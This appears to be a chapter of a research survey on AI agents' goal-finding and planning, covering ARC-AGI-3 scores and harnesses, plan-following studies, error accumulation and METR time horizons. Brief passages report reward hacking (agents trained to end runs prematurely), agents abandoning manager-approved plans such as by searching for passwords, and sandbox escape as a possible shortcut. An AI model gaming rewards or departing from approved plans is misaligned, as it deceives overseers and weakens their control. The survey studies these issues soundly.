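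ARC Prize puts human performance at 100%, but an average person who played every game would probably score well below that. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. For many games, six or more did.

### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 understood, and what they missed

ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. An April revision of the technical paper reported 0.50% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%.

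ARC Prize then reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models to find out why. Its staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so its traces come from separate runs in which ARC Prize asked it to describe its thinking more explicitly.

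In the most common failure, the agent noticed what an action did but didn't draw the right conclusion from it. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one key turned the container and had seen by step 6 that another applied paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to reproduce the pattern in the corner. In cn04, it had found the right way to turn and place a shape by step 23. It then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was treating irrelevant changes in the top row as progress. Opus scored 0% on both games.

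The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. In cd82 it kept returning to the ideas of falling sand and Flood-It, a colour-filling game. The model formed a theory of the whole game from a visual resemblance and used its moves to test things that the game did not contain.

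In the most worrying failure, Opus solved the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus had settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. An office agent could fail in the same way if a shortcut worked once for reasons it misunderstood, and it would trust the shortcut more the next time.

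The two models also failed in different ways, which their nearly identical scores did not show. Opus tended to form a theory early and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and sometimes named the right one, but did not commit to it. In ar25, a game built around mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations. Opus recognised the mirror effect by its fourth step.

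According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (June 2026), Opus 4.8 identified objects and systems on the screen where Opus 4.7 had seen pictures. Opus 4.8 won early levels, but despite this better understanding it still committed to a wrong sub-goal, and it scored 1.5%.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten. The model had begun to translate the games into algebra, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it worked out equations for reflections by itself.

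In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, both defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best results of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for $18,817.

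Both figures come from 55 unpublished games, so the 62.7% run cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

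The table shows the scores from September to November 2026. The main column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which seems to list each model's higher score. Most of the Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation published on 4 December.

| Date | Model | Listed score | With the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 99.95% | 62.7% (Astra) |
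| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 35.00% | |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.26% | |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 10.05% | |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 72.44% | |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.37% | |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2.82% | |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 0.42% | |
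| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5.81% | |
| 19 October | Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 0.17% | |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 2.55% | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% | 70.3% (Astra) |

Most models either solve nearly everything or score around 10% or less. This fits ARC Prize's observation that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

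Much smaller systems have also improved. ARC Prize runs a competition for open-source agents that must run offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card and nine hours of computing. The agent tests guesses with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The test games don't change its weights, so anything it learns about a game is in those files or in its working text.

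### What the harness contributes

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) states the sceptical view in its title. Changing the harness, the software around the model, raised the same model's score by 37 percentage points, so the harness accounts for part of the score.

Memory explains much of the difference. A player with only its notes loses whatever it didn't write down, such as why it rejected a rule 40 moves earlier. Astra's notes were unusually good, but even they did not replace a fuller memory. It invented a shorthand in which "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the time, the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Other entries were plans that listed changes to a mechanism in the order Astra meant to make them.

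The results at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping more of the game's history.

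OpenAI had found something similar with an older model. The two settings in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the model's reasoning and compacted long conversations. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82, the paint game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings enabled.

These settings contain no information about the games, which matters in judging them. ARC Prize had originally refused to use harnesses for official scores, partly because of a test with Opus 4.6. The researchers who built the harness in that test had seen only three of the public games. The harness raised Opus's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but on another, Opus scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness can help a model do well on some games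 without making it better at new ones.

Chollet has since ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reported in the summer. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the company reports them and their cost. This seems sensible, because people who play the games also remember what they have tried, and few people would discount their results for that. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

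The harness cannot explain the whole rise either. Without the Provider Adapter, the best score still went from under 1% in March to 81.2% in November. ARC Prize also reports that Tufa Labs, which won an earlier prize in the competition, found that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise.

Even so, a good procedure can greatly improve a weaker model's results. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a procedure in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Using Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 for games on which Opus scored below 80, they reached about 99% on the public games. Those games are easier than the private ones, and the procedure allowed a second attempt at the hard ones. But Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on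 unpublished games without such help. Its main weakness had been committing to a wrong sub-goal, which the procedure is meant to prevent by making the model test its theory before acting on it.

When given a place to run code, Astra did some of this unprompted. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third for moving patrols and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. Astra built these skills for a single game, whereas agents with skill libraries keep theirs for later tasks.

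### General goal-finding, or skill at this kind of game?

There is good reason to think the high scores reflect a general ability. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and rejected games that were too similar to one another. Random play should almost never solve a level after the tutorial. An agent that finishes nearly all the games, in fewer moves than most people, must be able to form a theory of how an unfamiliar system works and find a goal in it.

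The main reason to doubt what ARC-AGI-3 scores show is that models could be trained on similar games. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, overfitted their models to its earlier benchmarks by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. A company could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The model would still have to work out each new game, but it would have learned what sort of goals such games tend to have, and nobody could rule this out from its score alone.

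The games are also a narrow test of goal-setting. ARC Prize's original prompt included the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A person therefore sets the final goal, as in the office example, and the agent has to discover what the game's designer defined as winning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes goal-setting as depending partly on an agent's "own intrinsic drive", but the benchmark can't show whether an agent has one. It tests whether the agent can infer the designer's intention and form sub-goals to fulfil it.

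That ability is still valuable, and people rely on it whenever they give an agent a vague instruction. But outside a game there may be no single right answer, and no new level appears to confirm a correct guess. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, found Astra impressive because it built explicit models of the games. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

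Exploring is also safer in a game. At worst, a player who presses an unknown key loses a move or has to restart the level. An agent that learns a company's systems by trial and error could delete a file or send an e-mail that can't be recalled. Astra ran its own code in a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out. This is mildly reassuring, since reading a game's code would be a quick way to discover the goal. But Astra could already win nearly every game by playing it, so it had little need to break out.

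## Web tasks and puzzles: how agents split a task and where plans fail

In web tasks, the user usually states the goal, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover it. A user might ask an agent to "find the filming location of this series and show it on a map", which the agent has to do through dozens of clicks and searches. Most agents handle such tasks by working towards sub-goals. A plan with sensible sub-goals can still fail because the agent may not stick to it and small mistakes add up over a long task.

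### Options, managers and workers

Researchers in reinforcement learning described sub-tasks mathematically long before today's language models existed. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the options framework. An option is a stretch of behaviour that an agent can choose as if it were a single action, and it has three parts:

- I, the set of situations in which the option may start
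- π, the policy that chooses actions while the option runs
- β(s), the probability that the option stops in situation s

"Log in" could be an option for a web agent. It can start on any page with a login form. Its policy types the name and password and presses the button. It stops when the account page appears, and perhaps also after three failed attempts, so that the agent can try something else. If a task takes 60 clicks and each option covers ten of them, the agent has to plan a sequence of only six options.

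A plan in plain English usually leaves out β, the termination condition. For example, "Log in, then find the orders page" names two options but includes no test for when either is finished, so the agent has to judge when to move on.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a hierarchy of managers and workers in 1992. A manager sets a sub-goal, and a worker is rewarded for reaching it, even if the sub-goal does not help with the larger task. The worker gets a clear signal to learn from, but has no reason to object to a pointless or harmful sub-goal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, traces today's division between planner and executor to this design. Orchestrators and sub-agents follow the same pattern.

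### Planning first or one step at a time

A language-model agent can write a complete plan before it acts, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Step-by-step agents are more common because developers assume that frequent checks help an agent recover from surprises. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on questions whose answers were in databases or on Wikipedia.

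In one example, the task is to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A full plan lists the steps: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the staff numbers. Software runs these steps without calling the model again unless one fails, in which case the model writes a new plan for the rest based on what has happened so far. The step-by-step agent has the same tools, but the model chooses each call separately.

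The researchers ran four models on about 3,000 questions, three times each. In 15 of 20 comparisons, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points. Some of the larger differences favored full plans and others favored working step by step. On one set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.9% with full plans and 57.7% step by step. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% with full plans and 61.5% step by step. Working step by step typically used two to three times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), because the model had to reread the tool descriptions before every call.

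Otani and colleagues then made the tools harder to use, for example by returning one search result instead of ten. Accuracy usually fell by similar amounts under both methods. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, the step-by-step agent repeated an identical call on 66.9% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 13.9% for the agent with full plans. In one run, the step-by-step agent searched for the director John Schlesinger's occupations, got an error, and ran the same search again. The researchers suspect that writing a whole new plan makes a model reconsider its approach instead of retrying the last step.

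These questions were well defined, and the tools were stable. The full-plan agent also replanned only when a call failed, so it could carry a wrong but plausible answer into the next step. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a complete plan made at the start would be guesswork. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on how uncertain the environment is.

In *Beyond Entangled Planning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) think that the larger problem is a single history that mixes everything together. Their system divides a task into a graph of sub-tasks and gives each one only the information it needs. An agent looking for flights doesn't have to read a long record of searches for tourist attractions, and if the flight search goes wrong, only that part needs a new plan. On a travel-planning test with DeepSeek-V3.2, the system met 32.5% of the hard constraints, compared with 15% for a step-by-step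 agent. But fewer than 1% of its travel plans met every requirement. Solving each sub-task well is not enough, because a limit such as a total budget connects them all.

### MiRA: rewards for reaching milestones

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents fail on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in 48% of its runs, often repeating the same few actions. In another typical failure, an agent asked to find the Pennsylvania filming location of "The Chair" opened the page for a 2007 film of that name at step 3 and never recovered.

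The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write sub-goals for each task, with two worked examples for each type of website. For a request to review a to-do list on the software site GitLab and open the first item, the sub-goals were to log in, go to the list, review it and open the item.

They then checked whether completing the sub-goals was related to success. When an agent completed all of them, it succeeded 79% of the time. But only 60% of successful runs had completed them all, because agents sometimes found another route. The share of completed sub-goals was a better guide. When one run succeeded and another failed, the successful one had the higher share about 84% of the time. The sub-goals therefore measured progress well, but requiring all of them would have been too strict.

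At each step, the improved Gemini agent reviews its history and checks which milestones it has reached, whether it has completed the current one and what remains. This check gives the agent the stopping rule it lacked. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 23.0% to 32.1% and reduced the share of stuck runs to 40%.

The training method, MiRA, uses the same milestones to deal with a problem in reinforcement learning. If an agent is rewarded only after 20 clicks, it is hard to tell which clicks helped. An agent that fails at the last click gets the same reward, zero, as one that fails at the first.

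MiRA assigns every step of a successful run a progress value between 0 and 1. Suppose a run has three sub-goals and lasts nine steps, and the agent completes the first sub-goal at step 2 and the second at step 4. Progress is 1/3 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 4, and a straight line between them gives 1/2 at step 3. The last third is spread over the steps up to the end of the run, so progress at step 7 is 2/3 + (3/5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.87. A second model learns to predict these values, and the agent's reward at each step becomes:

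r′ = r + α[P(next state) − P(present state)]

Here r is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, P is the predicted progress, and α sets the weight given to progress. Because the bonus depends on the change in P, an agent that moves backwards loses what it gained by moving forwards. This makes it harder to earn a high score by repeatedly making and undoing progress. MiRA also keeps a separate estimate of the chance of final success, trained only on whether runs succeeded.

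The table gives WebArena-Lite success rates for the smaller models. "Imitation" means training on examples of completed tasks. AWR, DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

| Model | As supplied | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebGLM (6B) | 18.2% | | |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 6.1% | 22.4% | |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | | 20.6% | AWR 28.5%, DigiRL 30.3%, WebRL 38.8% |
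| Gemma 3 (12B) | 6.4% | 30.9% | DigiRL 33.3%, WebRL 35.1%, MiRA 43.0% |

Among larger models without extra training, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.6%. These models are all old now, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the scores.

About two thirds of Gemma's rise from 6.4% to 43.0% came from imitation. MiRA added the remaining 12 points, while WebRL added four from the same starting point. Without the milestone rewards, MiRA reached only about 35%.

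The researchers also tested two changes to the method. MiRA's normal update rule can make bad actions less likely as well as good ones more likely. With a rule that could only make good actions more likely, success ended at about 33%. MiRA also scores an action partly by how the whole run turned out. When the researchers scored actions by looking only one step ahead, success fell to about 25% early in training and later recovered to just over 37%.

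MiRA reduced the share of Gemma's runs that got stuck from about 33% to 21%, but the share in which the agent stopped on the wrong page or with the wrong answer rose to about 31%. Training had rewarded successful endings, so agents learned to end their runs even when they were unsure. The model that judged success made this worse, because it often accepted the right page without checking the details of the answer. This is a mild form of reward hacking, and milestones did not prevent it. Milestones also help little when the agent can't reach the first one.

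### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans. They gave each plan to an ordinary step-by-step agent running on the same model and checked whether the agent completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

Agents kept to the plan in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model, when doing household tasks in a simulated home, fixing software bugs or doing one set of web tasks. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, the range was 42–68%. Agents kept to long plans least often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

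The measure is rough. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly with each other, and the checking program agreed with them about as well. Leaving a plan also isn't always a mistake, because a step may turn out to be unnecessary.

Agents did better, however, when they had to follow the plan. With DeepSeek-V4, agents completed 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one they were free to ignore. When software handed out the planned sub-goals one by one, they completed 84%. Another version reached 92%, but it tried several plans and picked the most promising result, so extra attempts explain part of its lead. On software bugs, enforcing the plan raised the success rate only from 36% to 44%. On the household tasks, another model's rating of a plan hardly predicted whether the agent would succeed.

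These results also matter for supervision, because an agent may soon abandon the plan its manager approved. Approving a plan that doesn't include searching for passwords gives weak protection against such a search unless someone also checks the agent's actions.

### Planning, tool selection and execution

Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, tried to find out which part of an agent's work most limits its success. They separated three jobs that one model normally does together. In the travel-costs example, the planner decides it is time to use a tool, the selector picks the e-mail tool, and the executor fills in the address and the message.

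Cao and Liu first used Claude Opus 5.5 for all three jobs, then replaced it in one job at a time with a weaker model, either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each combination attempted each of 600 simulated business tasks once.

| Job given to the weaker model | Success with Haiku 5.5 | Success with Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 5.5 in all jobs) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
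| Tool selection | 26% | 32% |
| Tool execution | 23% | 30% |

Weaker planning hurt performance the most in both columns. The paper's text gives different figures for Haiku, with success falling from 29% to 15% when Haiku did the planning, but the three jobs rank in the same order.

"Planning" here means only choosing, at each turn, whether to search for a tool, use one or finish. If the planner finishes too early, the task ends and the stronger models in the other jobs can't complete it. This alone may make planning look like the most important job.

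Instructions on how work is done in each business area made a larger difference, raising Opus from 33% to 55% and Haiku from 14% to 38%. Haiku with instructions therefore scored higher than Opus without them. Cao and Liu compiled the accompanying list of tools from the test tasks, so the agents also had less to search through. Even so, much of what looks like poor planning may be unfamiliarity with the work, which written notes or a stored skill can fix without a better model.

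### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs a mistake, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% reliability:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right therefore fails nearly two such tasks in three.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in per-step reliability lets an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99% reliability, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, compared with about 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests can therefore hide progress, and the effect may help explain why the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown so fast.

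Repairing errors has a similar effect. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

In a 100-step task where each step is 99% reliable, repairing half the mistakes raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine tenths raises it to 90%. An agent can make quite a few mistakes and still succeed if it is good at catching them and they are reversible.

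Noticing a mistake is often harder than fixing it. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. In one comparison, a model that was right 66% of the time corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while one that was right 94% of the time corrected only 16.7%. One possible explanation is that the better model's remaining errors are more fundamental, and so harder to correct. A program crash gives the agent outside information, but a wrong figure in a cost report produces no error message.

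The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that models are more likely to make mistakes when their working text already contains mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, though reasoning before answering reduced it. Chen and colleagues describe a related pattern in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a long simulation of a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered, so an average error rate is a poor guide to how such a system will perform.

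*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far error correction can go under ideal conditions. Its task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need just over a million. The researchers made every move a separate task. For each one, they had the model answer repeatedly, discarding answers that showed signs of trouble, until one answer was ahead by k votes.

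To see why voting helps, suppose each vote is right with probability p, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the votes are independent. The right answer then wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, which leaves only a 34% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle. A lead of four raises the chance to 99%. Real tasks rarely divide into small questions with one right answer, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so few tasks allow this kind of voting.

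### Do language models plan at all?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan on their own. His group's PlanBench includes Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. In the group's 2023 tests, GPT-4 produced working plans only about 12% of the time on average. The researchers also disguised problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, which left the logic unchanged. Models did much worse on the disguised problems, which suggested that they were recalling familiar plans. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of disguised ones. Kambhampati recommended that models propose plans and separate programs check them.

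In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a river-crossing puzzle and a game of jumping checkers. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

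Alex Lawsen replied that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also found that models could solve a large Tower of Hanoi when asked for a short program instead of a list of moves. He is clearly right about the impossible puzzles, but his objection about length is less convincing for smaller towers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with up to eight disks, where Apple had reported almost complete collapse, and reported that no answers were cut off.

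Accumulated errors better explain why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 53% with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the error rate per move never changes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by giving models the algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle, with scrambled labels so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Their accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

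This can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. A model that planned equally well in any setting would be unlikely to show that pattern, so familiarity with the puzzle probably mattered too.

Results from newer models have largely superseded Kambhampati's original evidence. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved about 97% of problems on four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised. The paper's method, which has models write the problem in a formal planning language, did no better with Gemini. GPT-5.4 performed much worse alone but reached 100% on three of the four sets with the method. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares models with LAMA, a classical planning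 program, and reports that the best models perform comparably.

Other puzzles remain difficult. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested models on very hard Sudokus, a puzzle called Snowflake and large mazes. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of them. In October Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the 50 Sudokus and hit its output limit on 14, while GPT-6 Astra solved 68%. Both solved every Snowflake puzzle, but only 26% of the mazes. The models had to work out their answers in text. An agent that can run code could use a short route-finding program on a maze, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, so the maze scores probably understate what these models can do with tools.

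## METR's time horizons: how long a task agents can finish

Because small errors add up over a long task, the length of the tasks an agent can complete is a useful measure of its ability. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tracks this as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026.

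### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which usually takes at least a week or two for each model.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, this is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
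3. METR chooses a harness for the model using a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set.
4. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and people review them. An agent that tricked the checking program should not get credit for solving the task.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

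The second step relies on limited data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks that METR was using in the first half of 2026. Typically, about four people had attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

The curve in the fifth step has this formula:

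ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, doubling the task's length always lowers the right-hand side by β, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to 20.

At p = 1/2 the left-hand side is ln 1 = 0, which gives the 50% horizon:

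h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At p = 0.8 the left-hand side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon and the slope:

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is ten hours, the factor 2^(−1.39/0.6) is about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is about two hours. On the same curve, the agent completes 65% of five-hour tasks, 35% of 20-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks.

The 99% horizon would be three minutes. That figure would matter most to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

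The curve is also shallower than it would be if errors simply accumulated. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), rather than a fifth. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when its estimated horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each task.

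### The update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published results that included much longer tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which comes to roughly tenfold a year:

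2^(12/3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons had doubled about every seven months, growing a little over threefold a year. The table shows some of the earlier estimates. The last row is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others are from METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
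| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In January METR had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or just under three months, so the 3.6-month figure doesn't show a sudden acceleration. The time horizon grew from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but growth since early 2025 has clearly been faster than the old seven-month trend.

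In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave 24 hours as a median forecast for the end-of-year time horizon. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's. The November figure is far closer to the January forecast. Trusting the earlier trend would have produced a better forecast than reacting to a single striking result, though the new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones.

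### How far to trust the numbers

The intervals in the table widen as the horizons grow. For GPT-4 the top of the interval is about four times the bottom, and for Opus 4.6 it is more than 12 times. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the older set, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few failures for estimating the upper end of the curve. Longer tasks help, but timing people on them is expensive, so more of their lengths are likely to be estimates.

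ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. Accounting for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a person who gives up on a hard task after six hours is otherwise left out of the average. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put METR's latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

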